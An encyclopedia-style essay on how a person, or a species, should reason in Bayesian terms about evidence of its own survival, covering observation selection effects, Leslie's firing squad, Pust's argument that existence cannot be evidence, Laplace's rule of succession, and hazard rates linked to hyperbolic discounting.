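# How an agent should reason about its own survival and possible destruction

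## What is unusual about evidence of one's own survival?

How an agent should reason about its own survival is a problem in Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs in light of evidence. An agent, whether a single person or a whole species looking back over its past, can find out that it survived a danger, but never that it didn't. Philosophers, cosmologists and people who estimate the risk of catastrophes disagree about how much this one-sidedness matters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors who trust their own history will underestimate the dangers they face. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the one-sidedness is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks.

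### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with an example about staying alive. Its author strongly believes "I am alive" but is only fairly confident of still being alive at the next conference presentation. Most Bayesians accept two rules for credences. The first is that credences in a set of possibilities that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to 1. The second, called conditionalization, is that when an agent learns E, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E.

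Here is a harmless example. Anna buys a light bulb from a bin in which half the bulbs come from a sound batch and half from a faulty one. A sound bulb has a 1 in 10 chance of blowing each time someone switches it on, and a faulty bulb has a 6 in 10 chance. Before she tries the bulb, her credences are these:

| | Lights | Blows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound bulb | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Faulty bulb | 0.20 | 0.30 |

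Her credence that the bulb is sound (her prior) is 0.5, the sum of the top row. She flips the switch and the bulb lights. To conditionalize, she first sets everything in the "blows" column to zero, because it conflicts with what she saw. She then divides the remaining entries, 0.45 and 0.20, by their total, 0.65, so that they add up to 1 again. Her new credence that the bulb is sound (her posterior) is about 0.69. If the bulb had blown, the same steps would have lowered her credence to about 0.14.

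The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A sound bulb lights with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.4, so the ratio is 2.25. Even odds that the bulb is sound become odds of 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69, as before. When the ratio is 1, the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well and her credences should not change.

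### The fishing net

Anna's switch could have given her either result, but some ways of gathering evidence can give only one. The physicist Arthur Eddington told a story about this, which MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, reproduces. An ichthyologist hauls in a net and concludes from the catch that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which slip through this net. The ichthyologist replies that whatever the net can't catch isn't fish.

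Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, starts from a simpler version, in which a net brings up a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. One hypothesis is that all the fish in the pond are that big, and another is that half of them are smaller. If the net holds fish of every size and samples at random, the catch has probability 1 on the first hypothesis and about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> on the second, which nearly settles the question in favor of the first. If the net lets small fish through, the catch will be all big on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch is no evidence about whether the pond contains small fish.

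Thomas shows that evidence can still be informative when it couldn't have come out differently. Suppose Sarah is fishing with a wide-mesh net, and she knows that its designer knew the pond well and meant it to catch every fish there. The wide mesh is then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one with it. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including why the mesh is wide.

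The net is an example of an observation selection effect, which is a limit on what anyone can observe that comes either from how they gather data or from the conditions needed for an observer to exist. Bostrom keeps the term for the second sort, and his first example is life on Earth. However rare intelligent life may be, whoever asks about it will come from a planet where it arose. So the fact that it arose here does not favour "intelligent life is common" over "intelligent life is rare", as long as we would expect it somewhere under both hypotheses. Asking every alien in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on their planet wouldn't help either, because all of them would answer yes.

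Bostrom also quotes a story from Francis Bacon. A man's hosts show him a picture, hanging in a temple, of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. He asks where the people who drowned after their vows are painted. Bostrom does not count this as an observation selection effect in his strict sense, because someone could have noticed that the sailors were missing. Although the drowned sailors could not ask, the man in the temple could have asked at the harbour which ships never came home.

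### What a mortal agent cannot learn

Anna would be in the sailors' position if she were picking a breathing set for a dive instead of a bulb, again from a bin that is half sound and half faulty. The chance of failure on any one dive is still 1 in 10 for a sound set and 6 in 10 for a faulty one, but now a failure kills her. The numbers in the table stay the same, with the columns relabelled "lives" and "dies". Anna can only ever use the "lives" column, because a mortal agent can learn that it survived but never that it died. With the bulb, her credence that she had a sound one could rise to 0.69 or fall to 0.14. With the breathing set, it rises to 0.69 if she survives, and if she dies she no longer has any credences.

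Surviving divers' confidence in their equipment is well calibrated on average, even though the experiment looks rigged because the divers with reason to lose confidence are dead. Suppose that, of a thousand divers, 500 have sound sets and 500 have faulty ones. On average, 450 of those with sound sets and 200 of those with faulty sets survive. So 450 of the 650 survivors, or 69%, have sound sets, which is exactly the credence that conditionalization gives each survivor. The 200 survivors with faulty sets are too optimistic, but so are the 200 people in every thousand whose faulty bulb happens to light. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, make the general point that Bayesian inference never guaranteed a good answer on every possible set of data.

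So one-sided evidence need not be misleading. But this defence depends on there being many divers, and on Anna being entitled to think of herself as one of the 650. If there has only ever been one diver and one dive, it is less obvious that she may treat her survival as one of two possible results, since she could not have observed the other.

### Three propositions that are easy to confuse

Some of the trouble comes from running together "I exist now", "I survived that danger" and "I will exist tomorrow".

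"I exist now" is the safest thing Anna can believe. Pust (2007) argues in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* that it has probability 1 whenever she could consider it, and so can never be evidence of anything for her. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) disagrees, maintaining that a theory should lose credence if it makes the existence of observers extremely unlikely, even though no observer could have found the world lifeless.

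"I survived that danger" is more informative, because it is partly about the past. Anna can doubt it while being certain that she exists. Suppose she wakes in a hospital bed, unable to remember whether she made the dive or the skipper called it off. When a nurse tells her that she dived and the set held, she learns something she didn't know. Before the dive, her credence that she would survive it was 0.65, the total of the "lives" column.

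"I will exist tomorrow" is a forecast. Suppose Anna plans to dive again tomorrow with the same set and faces no other danger. If she may treat her survival as she treated the lit bulb, she now has credence 0.69 that the set is sound and 0.31 that it is faulty. Her credence that she will survive the second dive is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.75. This is higher than the 0.65 she started with, but it still leaves about a one in four chance of dying.

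An agent can misinterpret its own survival in two opposite ways. It may think, "Of course I survived, or I wouldn't be here to ask," and dismiss its survival as uninformative because it is certain that it exists now. Or it may think, "I have always come through so far," and treat having survived past dangers as a guarantee that it will survive the next one. Neither inference is valid as it stands, although there may be some truth in both.

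### The survivor and the bystander

We can test whether the one-sidedness matters by giving the same evidence to someone who was never at risk. Suppose Ben watches the dive from the boat. He knows everything Anna knows about the bin and the failure rates, and he will be alive whether or not she surfaces. If she surfaces, his credence that her set is sound rises to 0.69, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.14. Nobody finds Ben's reasoning odd, since his situation is the same as in the light bulb example. Anna is the survivor, who would not be there to reason if the danger had killed her, and Ben is the bystander. Having been the one in danger changes what the evidence is worth if and only if the two of them ought to have different credences after she surfaces.

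Thomas thinks they ought to agree, and argues for this with a larger-scale case. Suppose Earth has one inhabitant per generation, and before each generation there is some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, which might end life on the planet. Jack is the latest inhabitant. Jill is his contemporary on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and she learns all about Earth. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. Thomas stipulates that the two share nearly all their evidence. Both know the geological record and how the eruptions work, apart from how likely they are. Both also know that Jack and Jill exist, and each knows "I am Jack or Jill". Jack's only additional evidence is "I am Jack". Whatever the true chance of an eruption, he could be either of exactly two people, and the natural view is that they are equally likely. So learning which of them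 he is has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two hypotheses about the eruptions, and he should have the same credences about them as Jill.

Jill clearly learns something when she finds out that someone is still alive on Earth. Thomas says that Jack learns it too, because before he looks he has no way of knowing that he lives on Earth, and for all he can tell he might be Jill. Someone who agrees with Pust would probably question whether Jack can count his own existence as something he has found out, since he has never been in a position to doubt it.

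A self-locating belief, such as "I am Jack", is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) takes its main examples from two papers of 1979. In John Perry's, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he lacked the belief "I am making a mess". When he got it, he stopped walking and fixed the sack. In David Lewis's, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

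Conditionalization handles beliefs like these poorly. Once the rule raises a credence to 1, it never lowers it again. That works for a permanent fact such as the atomic number of lead, but not for "it is not yet noon", which soon stops being true. Epistemologists have proposed several repairs, many of which match a belief held today with its counterpart tomorrow, so that Wednesday's "it is raining today" becomes Thursday's "it rained yesterday". Anna's forecasts about herself fit this scheme badly. Tonight's "I will be alive tomorrow" should match tomorrow's "I am alive today", but if the forecast is false, Anna won't be there tomorrow to hold the second belief.

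Self-location can also be evidence about what the world is like when the hypotheses disagree about how many people there are. In another of Thomas's examples, Jacob knows that he is somebody but not who, and he doesn't know whether the world has 10 people or 100. Learning "I am Jacob" favours the small world by a factor of ten, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob there and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. Fatal dangers change how many people there are, so this sort of reasoning may apply to them. Brewer and colleagues describe two well-known rules for such reasoning, which often support opposite conclusions. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if one were randomly drawn from the observers who exist, while the self-indication assumption favours hypotheses with more observers in one's situation.

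Anna's dive leaves three questions. One is whether her survival justifies as much added confidence in her breathing set as Ben gains, or less, or none. Philosophers usually debate this using the case of a prisoner whose firing squad all miss.

The number of other observers may matter to what a survivor can infer, whether they are divers who took the same risk or people far away who were never in danger. Brewer and colleagues think it can matter in at least one case, because someone who lives through a worldwide calamity has some evidence that a large proportion of humanity did too.

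Anna's beliefs about her own destruction may be incoherent. Before the dive, her credence that the set is sound is 0.5, but she knows that the only credence she could hold afterwards, if she conditionalizes, is 0.69. Ordinarily, someone who knows what they will reasonably believe tomorrow should believe it today.

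## Is my existence, or my survival, evidence of anything?

When Anna comes up from her dive, she knows that she exists and that the dive didn't kill her. Philosophers have argued that neither fact can be evidence of anything for her. The argument about existence is harder to answer, and much of the confusion about survival comes from wrongly applying that argument to survival.

### Why existence might not be evidence

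Most Bayesians define evidence by its effect on probabilities. They count E as evidence for a hypothesis H if P(H | E and K) is greater than P(H | K), where K is everything else the agent knows and P(H | K) is the probability of H given K. Whether E supports H, and how strongly, depends on K. In an example of Pust's, Ted's fingerprints are on the safe of a burgled shop. The prints hardly count against him if the police know that he is the night manager and often opens the safe, but they are strong evidence against him if the police know that he is a disgruntled former employee with several convictions for burglary.

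Pust's argument in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* builds on this definition:

1. E is evidence for H, relative to K, if and only if P(H | E and K) is greater than P(H | K).
2. These probabilities are epistemic, which means that they measure how confident it is rational to be.
3. Epistemic probabilities are relative to an epistemic situation, roughly what the agent knows at the time.
4. The epistemic probability of "I exist" is 1 for me in every epistemic situation I could occupy.
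5. So "I exist" cannot be evidence for me.

The conclusion follows because K always includes "I exist". Adding it again changes nothing, so the two probabilities that were supposed to differ are equal. The same goes for anything that follows from my existence, either by reasoning alone, such as "something exists", or together with the rest of what I know. If I know that I can't live without oxygen, then relative to that knowledge the presence of oxygen is not evidence of anything for me. But the argument only works in the first person. Ben can treat Anna's existence as evidence, since he could easily not have known about her.

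This argument seems at first to prove too much. Once an agent is certain of any fact, that fact has probability 1 for her, and by the same reasoning it can no longer be evidence for anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and usually credit Clark Glymour with first stating it, in 1980. Suppose a doctor has known for weeks that a patient has a rash, and today she reads about a disease that causes such rashes. The rash is obviously evidence that the patient has the disease, even though she was certain of the rash before she heard of the disease.

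The usual solutions to the problem of old evidence set aside the agent's knowledge of the old fact. We can ask how learning of the rash would have changed the doctor's earlier probabilities, or what she would think now if she didn't know about it. Both methods work for the rash because there was a time when she hadn't seen it, and she might never have seen it. They fail for "I exist" because no rational agent has ever wondered whether she exists and then found out that she does. Pust calls this the strong problem of old evidence.

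### Betting against one's own existence

Some Bayesians would dispute the fourth premise. They hold that credences just have to obey the axioms of probability, which, as usually formulated, require certainty only about logical truths. "I exist" is not a logical truth in the ordinary sense, so they don't consider a credence of 0.9 in it irrational.

Pust answers them with their own favourite argument for the axioms, the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that will lose her money however things turn out. If my credence in "it is raining or it isn't" were only 0.9, I would think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is neither raining nor not raining, which can never happen. Likewise, if my credence in "I exist" were 0.9, I would think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays me a dollar if I don't exist, and I could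 never collect the dollar.

But a guaranteed loss isn't enough to show that someone is irrational. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything other than H<sub>2</sub>O, so a bet against it is also sure to lose, but someone who has never studied chemistry isn't irrational for doubting it. Pust therefore borrows a condition from David Christensen, that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality only if someone could work it out a priori, without knowing how the world happens to be. A bookie who wants to exploit my doubts about my existence needs to know almost nothing about the world except that someone is there to bet with him.

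That "only" is a weak spot. Every bookie also knows that he is offering a bet, so a bet against "someone is offering me a bet" is just as sure to lose. Yet I could be uncertain whether anyone will offer me a bet today, and I might learn something if someone does. The difference is that I could have beliefs without anyone offering me a bet, but I couldn't have beliefs without existing. Pust makes this point too, and it seems to be enough to support the argument without the bets, which only illustrate a defect that one has to recognise independently. Still, the fourth premise is very plausible without them.

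### Probabilities that nobody could hold

The second premise is more open to attack. Inductive logicians going back to Rudolf Carnap distinguish how confident an agent is from how strongly one proposition supports another. The rash supports the disease to some degree, and that degree doesn't change when the doctor first sees the rash, although her credence does. If evidence depends on support rather than credence, then "I exist" could have a probability below 1 in the relevant sense, and it could raise the probability of a hypothesis.

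Pust replies with a dilemma. If the degrees of support are credences that some rational agent could have, then "I exist" must get 1, for the reasons already given. If no rational agent could have them, then the definition of evidence no longer captures the idea it was meant to capture, that learning E makes it rational to be *more* confident of H. The doctor is more confident than she was before she saw the rash, but for someone's own existence there is no earlier or alternative state to compare with. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who did want to use our existence as evidence, admitted that nobody could ever have had the priors they needed. They hoped that this was an ordinary case of old evidence. Pust thinks it is much worse, because the state of mind they appeal to is logically impossible, rather than just one that nobody happened to be in.

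Climenhaga (2023) argues in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief* that the probability of A given B is the degree to which B supports A, a relation between two propositions that holds whether or not any mind grasps it. The probability of A on its own is the support that A gets from a priori truths. Roughly, someone whose evidence is B should believe A to the degree that B supports it. On this view, it wouldn't matter if nobody had ever started out with a priori truths as their only evidence, just as two towns can be nine miles apart without anyone having walked between them. Climenhaga's main reason for the view is that it makes better sense of how people reason with old evidence, including cases where a rational *initial* degree of belief gives the wrong number.

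Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, makes a related criticism of philosophers who model a person's situation as though that person's existence were fixed first and everything else were then settled to fit. Anna must exist before she can weigh any evidence, but it doesn't follow that her existence was settled before the other facts about the world, or that it gives her no evidence about them. The self-indication assumption treats her existence as evidence about those facts, and Hansen accepts the consequences, which include a massive shift of credence towards there being many universes.

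*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) describes a case in which doctors put the egg that became you in a petri dish just after it was fertilised. They either stored it carefully or threw it around the lab, which would very probably have ruined it. Kotzen finds it intuitive that your existence is evidence that they stored it carefully. Suppose the doctors toss a fair coin to decide what to do with each egg, that a stored egg always becomes a person, and that an egg they throw around becomes a person 1 time in 1,000. Out of 2,000 eggs, about 1,000 people will come from stored eggs and about one from an egg that was thrown around. Each of these people should therefore be nearly certain that their own egg was stored carefully.

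Pust's argument doesn't rule this out. It shows that a person's existence can't have *raised* her confidence from a lower value that she once rationally held. It doesn't settle what her starting confidence should be, given that she exists, so she could start at 1,000 in 1,001. With thousands of eggs, someone who accepts Pust's conclusion and someone who rejects it may well end up with the same credence and differ only about whether to call existence "evidence". With one egg and one coin toss, there are no similar people to count, and the dispute is about the right starting credence.

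### The firing squad

Survival seems different from existence, because the person who survived was around beforehand to wonder about it. The standard example is from the philosopher John Leslie. In the version Pust quotes, twelve expert marksmen each fire twelve rounds at a prisoner, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner laughs and says there is nothing to explain, since he wouldn't be there to notice if they hadn't missed, but hardly anybody who hears the story agrees with him.

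Suppose that before the volley he thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the squad has secretly agreed to miss. If it has, he is certain to survive. If it means to kill him, his chance of surviving is 1 in 1,000. His survival is therefore 1,000 times likelier if the squad meant to miss, so the odds that it did rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and he should now put the probability at about 91%.

Leslie's story is part of an argument about cosmic fine-tuning, the apparent fact that several constants of nature lie within the very narrow range that permits life. Some people take fine-tuning as evidence for a designer, or for a great many universes with different constants. One objection is that nobody could have observed constants that rule out life, so observing life-permitting ones shows nothing. Leslie uses the prisoner to reply that if this objection were sound, the prisoner's joke would be sound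 too.

Elliott Sober, who had pressed the objection against the design argument, at first accepted this. *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument* (Schnall 2009) sets out his reasoning in detail. Sober treats the prisoner like someone with a wide-meshed fishing net. We have to take into account how the observation came about, and the prisoner had to be there to make it. So Sober takes it as given that the prisoner is there afterwards to observe, then asks how likely he is to observe that he is alive. The probability is 1 whether the squad meant to miss or to kill him, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prisoner's credence stays at 1%.

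Sober had two explanations of why this seems so wrong. He suggested that we confuse the prisoner with a bystander, who could have seen the prisoner die and who really does have evidence of a fake execution. He also suggested that the prisoner may not compare likelihoods but may still conclude that a fake execution is more probable now than it was before. Schnall shows that this second suggestion can't work. By Bayes' theorem,

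P(fake | survived) = P(fake) × P(survived | fake) / P(survived).

If the background already guarantees survival, then P(survived | fake) and P(survived) are both 1, so P(fake | survived) equals P(fake), which is still 1%. The prisoner's survival is therefore not evidence of a fake, as Sober argued.

The 1% is also a poor guide for actual survivors. If 100,000 prisoners were in this position, about 1,000 would face a squad that means to miss, and they would all live. The other 99,000 would face a squad that means to kill, and about 99 of them would live. If all 1,099 survivors followed Sober's early advice, they would expect about 11 of them to owe their lives to a deliberate miss, when in fact about 1,000 do.

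This argument wrongly combines a likelihood ratio and a prior that come from different states of knowledge. The 1% is the prisoner's credence before the volley, when he did not take his survival as given. Once he does take it as given, noticing that he is alive tells him nothing more, but his credence should already be 91%, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves it there.

### What belongs in the background

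In *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, Weisberg (2005) made a closely related objection, that Sober was confused about which information an agent should treat as background. Before the volley, the prisoner doesn't know that he will observe his own survival. He knows only that if he observes whether he has survived, he will observe that he has. This is true whatever the squad intends, and it doesn't guarantee that he will observe anything. With only this as background, the chance that he will find himself alive is still 1 if the squad means to miss and 1 in 1,000 if it means to kill.

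This gives the right answer for the prisoner, but Schnall doubts the principle behind it. Weisberg seems to assume that a fact can be part of the background only if the agent knew it before the evidence came in, and Schnall finds no argument for that. The assumption also wouldn't help with fine-tuning, because people knew they existed long before any physicist measured a constant.

Kotzen thinks everyone in this exchange has been asking the wrong question, but agrees with them that we must use all our evidence, including what we know about how we got it. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence. In Kotzen's example, "A snake is slithering towards me" is some evidence that I am about to die, but "A corn snake is slithering towards me" isn't, because corn snakes are harmless. If I know the second, I shouldn't reason from the first. Kotzen rejects one way of meeting the requirement,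 which is to assume the information about how we got the evidence, *I*, before comparing how well the hypotheses predict the evidence, *E*. On this approach, *E* favours one hypothesis over another only if *E* is more probable given the first hypothesis and *I* than given the second hypothesis and *I*.

How much should then go into I? The size of the mesh clearly should. But it is also a fact about the process that it ended with a big fish in the net, and if that goes into I, the catch was certain on every hypothesis. Then no catch could ever be evidence about any pond, even with a fine mesh that lets nothing through. Kotzen calls this the line-drawing problem. Sober wanted everything about the process in the background and Weisberg only the conditionals about what one couldn't have observed. Kotzen's advice is to stop looking for the line and to treat I as one more piece of evidence. We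 should ask how probable each hypothesis makes E and I *together*, which is the probability of E given the hypothesis and I, multiplied by the probability of I given the hypothesis:

P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H).

For the prisoner, I is "I am there after the volley to observe" and E is "I observe that I am alive".

| | Squad means to miss | Squad means to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is there afterwards | 1 | 0.001 |
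| Chance that he observes he is alive, if he is there | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of both | 1 | 0.001 |

Sober's early calculation used only the middle row. The bottom row restores the ratio of 1,000 and therefore the 91%. It no longer matters whether we describe the big fish as part of the catch or as part of the process, because a fact that appears in both E and I still counts only once.

The formula also explains why leaving out the top row is harmless in many ordinary cases. Schnall mentions someone who denies that she snores because she stayed awake all last night and never heard herself do it. She was sure to hear nothing if she was awake. Presumably a snorer is as likely to try this as anybody else, so her being awake has the same probability on both hypotheses and cancels out. The width of a fishing net also cancels if the person who picks the net doesn't know what is in the pond, but not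 if they know and choose accordingly, as in Thomas's story of Sarah and Kotzen's very similar case of a research assistant. Being alive after a volley is like the net chosen with knowledge of the pond, because the probability of being alive depends on what we want to find out.

Schnall distinguishes the prisoner from the fisherman by causes, which is a real difference but doesn't seem to be the one that matters. The mesh explains why all the fish in the net are big, whereas the prisoner's survival guarantees that the shots missed but doesn't explain why they missed. Similarly, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't make it that tall. In the research assistant's case, however, the mesh does explain why the fish are big, and the wide mesh together with the big fish is still good evidence about the pond. Schnall finally recommends a better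 test, which is to consider which hypothesis would have led you, before the event, to expect it with more confidence. For the prisoner, this agrees with Kotzen.

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, would replace the requirement of total evidence with a rule that we may only use evidence described in terms that were available before we saw the outcome. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) replies that his counterexamples aren't genuine on at least one natural reading of the requirement. Either rule lets the prisoner use "I am alive after the volley" as evidence. He could have written those words on the wall of his cell the night before, so they meet Epstein's condition.

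### Existing and continuing to exist

At the end of his paper, Pust discusses the prisoner who survives a firing squad, because this case looks like a counterexample to his conclusion that existence can't be evidence. In the usual version, the prisoner learns other facts, such as that no bullet hit him, and these can be evidence even if his existence can't. To remove them, Pust supposes that the prisoner loses all his senses just after the squad fires and is aware only of being conscious. Does the prisoner then have any evidence?

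Pust thinks the prisoner may treat his survival as evidence. "I exist" is no use to him as evidence, but "I exist after the squad fires" can be useful, because before the volley he was far from certain of it. "I exist at 4:30 p.m. on January 15th, 2005" would also work, if he was due to be dead by then. Someone might object that "I exist after the squad fires" only means "I exist now, and now is after the squad fired", and that neither half of this can be evidence. Pust answers that the statement is not equivalent to that conjunction, because if the prisoner is going to survive, "I exist after the squad fires" is already true on the morning of the execution, when "now is after the squad fired" is still false.

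"I exist now" may express the same proposition every time the prisoner thinks it. If so, it always has probability 1, and he can't learn anything from it. It may instead express a new proposition at each moment. Then he could have doubted before the volley that he would exist after it, but he would have been certain at that earlier time that he existed *then*. Pust concludes that, on either reading, at most a person's *continued* existence can be evidence.

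So the prisoner can treat his being conscious as evidence of the squad's intentions only if he knows that the danger has come and gone. Before the squad fired, he would be conscious whatever it intended. Anna was in the same position in her hospital bed until the nurse told her that she had dived.

By 2009 Sober had accepted that the prisoner's survival is evidence that the firing squad missed deliberately, but he now argued that fine-tuning is different. According to Schnall, he made two changes to his argument. He took the evidence to be that we *observe* the constants to be right, not just that they are right, and he specified when each event happened. We can then treat the prisoner's being alive before the volley as background information and his being alive after it as new evidence. We can't do the same for fine-tuning, because nobody was alive before the constants had their values.

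Schnall isn't convinced. He thinks Sober picked out an event in the firing squad story that has no proper counterpart in the cosmic one, and that with a proper counterpart the difference disappears. Kotzen's egg example challenges the same difference. The woman who came from the egg was never conscious before the danger, just as nobody was conscious before the constants had their values, yet her existence seems to be evidence about how the doctors treated the egg. Kotzen can say this because he uses "probability" to mean how likely a hypothesis made an event, whatever anyone knows now, rather than a credence. For example, after hearing that Mary won the lottery three times in a row, we can still ask how likely that was if the lottery was fair. Pust means how confident a person could rationally have been. The two agree about survival, since the prisoner really did have a credence of about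 1% in being alive that afternoon. They disagree about existence, because there was never such a credence in that case.

Recent work on fine-tuning has mostly gone against Sober's objection without settling the larger argument. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, sorts the critics' objections into five groups, one of them about observation bias, and argues that none shows that we can attribute fine-tuning to chance, but doesn't say which explanation is right. It is also still disputed whether anyone can assign sensible probabilities to the constants. The prisoner is in a much better position than the cosmologists on this point, because he has some idea how often marksmen miss. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, addresses a worry unrelated to observers, that the usual argument for God relies on our knowing what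 God would be likely to do.

### Should the survivor and the bystander agree?

On Sober's early view, the bystander and the prisoner can watch the same volley and know the same things about the squad, yet the bystander rationally goes to 91% while the prisoner rationally stays at 1%. Schnall calls this somewhat bizarre. If the bystander's argument is good, the prisoner can make the same argument, and it is no less likely to lead to the truth when he makes it. Kotzen also counts this difference against any principle that implies it, although he allows that evidence may differ from person to person in other parts of epistemology.

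The prisoner and the bystander both started with a 1% credence that the execution was fake, both thought he would probably die, and both now know that he didn't. What they should believe depends on that shared knowledge. The bystander might have seen him fall, which would have reduced her credence in a fake execution to zero, whereas the prisoner, like Anna on her dive, ran no such risk of being proved wrong. But as Thomas says, it is not important in itself that one of them could not easily have had different evidence. What the bystander *would* have believed if the prisoner had died doesn't affect what she should believe now that he has survived, and it is hard to see why it should affect what he should believe.

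The prisoner and the bystander can certainly differ if they have different information. Suppose the bystander wasn't at the execution and only reads in a newspaper that, of a thousand prisoners who faced a firing squad that day, at least one is still alive. If each prisoner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving a squad that meant to kill him, there was about a 63% chance that at least one would survive even if every squad shot to kill. The report is therefore very weak evidence that any squad missed on purpose. The prisoner knows that a particular man survived a particular volley, which had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the squad meant to kill him. The bystander would know this too if she had been following his case from the beginning and the newspaper had printed his name.

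The same reasoning applies to Anna and Ben. When Anna surfaces, she should become as confident in her breathing set as Ben does. Her survival is much weaker evidence than the prisoner's, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 rather than 1,000, because a faulty set is much less deadly than a firing squad.

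## What does a long run of survivals teach about a risk?

After one safe dive, Anna should be somewhat more confident in her breathing set. If she dives with it every weekend for years, her confidence should keep growing, at a rate that depends on how unsure she was at the start.

With the bin, she knew that there were only two kinds of set. Suppose instead that she finds an old set in a shed and has no idea how reliable it is. Let p be the chance that it gets her through a dive, the same every time, and suppose she starts out thinking every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If she knew p, her chance of surviving n dives would be p<sup>n</sup>. As she doesn't, she has to average p<sup>n</sup> over all the values p might have:

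P(survive n dives) = ∫ p<sup>n</sup> dp = 1/(n + 1).

Her chance of surviving the next dive, given that she has survived n, is the chance of surviving n + 1 dives divided by the chance of surviving n:

P(survive the next | survived n) = [1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is 1/2 before the first dive, 2/3 after one, 11/12 after ten and 101/102 after a hundred. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the formula in the 18th century and applied it to the sun, which by his reckoning had risen every day for 5,000 years. The formula gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Similarly, Anna would learn more by having an engineer take the set apart than by counting dives.

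We can check the formula by counting divers. If 1,200 divers have sets that range evenly from useless to perfect, on average 600 survive the first dive, 400 the second and 300 the third. So of the 600 who survive one dive, two thirds survive the next. No set has improved, but the divers with bad sets have mostly died, so the sets still in use are better on average.

The formula is less comforting over longer periods. After n safe dives, the chance of surviving another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than a half when n is large. After a hundred safe dives, Anna has a 99% chance of surviving the next one but only about a 50% chance of surviving a hundred more.

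### A constant danger of unknown size

Many dangers are continuous and don't come in separate trials. We can describe them with the hazard rate, the chance of dying per unit of time, given survival so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of surviving until time t is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out what happens when an agent doesn't know λ. Suppose its prior is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that it considers low hazards more likely than high ones and expects a hazard of k on average. Its chance of surviving until t is then an average of all the survival curves, weighted by the prior:

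s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e<sup>−λ/k</sup> × e<sup>−λt</sup> dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

To find what the agent should believe if it does survive until t, we multiply the prior by e<sup>−λt</sup> and rescale. The result is another exponential distribution with a smaller mean:

expected hazard after surviving until t = k/(1 + kt).

Suppose someone initially expects a hazard of 2% a year. After surviving 50 years, they should expect 1%, and after 150 years, 0.5%. Eventually the starting estimate hardly matters. After 1,000 years, someone who began at 2% and someone who began at 20% should both expect about 0.1% a year, or roughly one divided by the number of years survived.

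Survival doesn't always mean that the danger is lower than it was at the start, because the danger may be growing, as human death rates do with age after childhood. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) describes a model in which each person's hazard rises with age but also depends on a frailty the person doesn't know. The longer people live, the less frail they should think they are, and if they learn this fast enough, it can cancel out the effect of ageing on the hazard they expect.

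A game of Russian roulette can show the two effects together. Suppose the revolver starts with six empty chambers. Before each round, a stranger tosses a coin, adds a cartridge if it lands heads, and spins the cylinder. The player then pulls the trigger. After surviving six rounds, she would expect the revolver to hold three cartridges if she ignored her survival, but she should expect about 1.9 if she takes it into account. The game has become more dangerous since it began, but probably by less than the coin tosses alone would suggest.

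### Survival and patience

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used the same prior to explain why people and animals discount rewards, which means valuing them less the later they come. One reason to discount is that the person waiting may die or the deal may collapse before the reward arrives. So we should multiply the reward's value by the chance of receiving it.

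If the hazard is constant and known, this chance is e<sup>−λt</sup>, and each extra day of waiting reduces the expected reward by the same proportion. If the agent has an exponential prior over the hazard, the chance is 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic and have found that it fits the choices of humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. To show why the two curves differ, the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) plots thirty exponential survival curves and their average. The steep curves soon drop to almost nothing, and after that the average falls slowly because only the shallow ones contribute to it.

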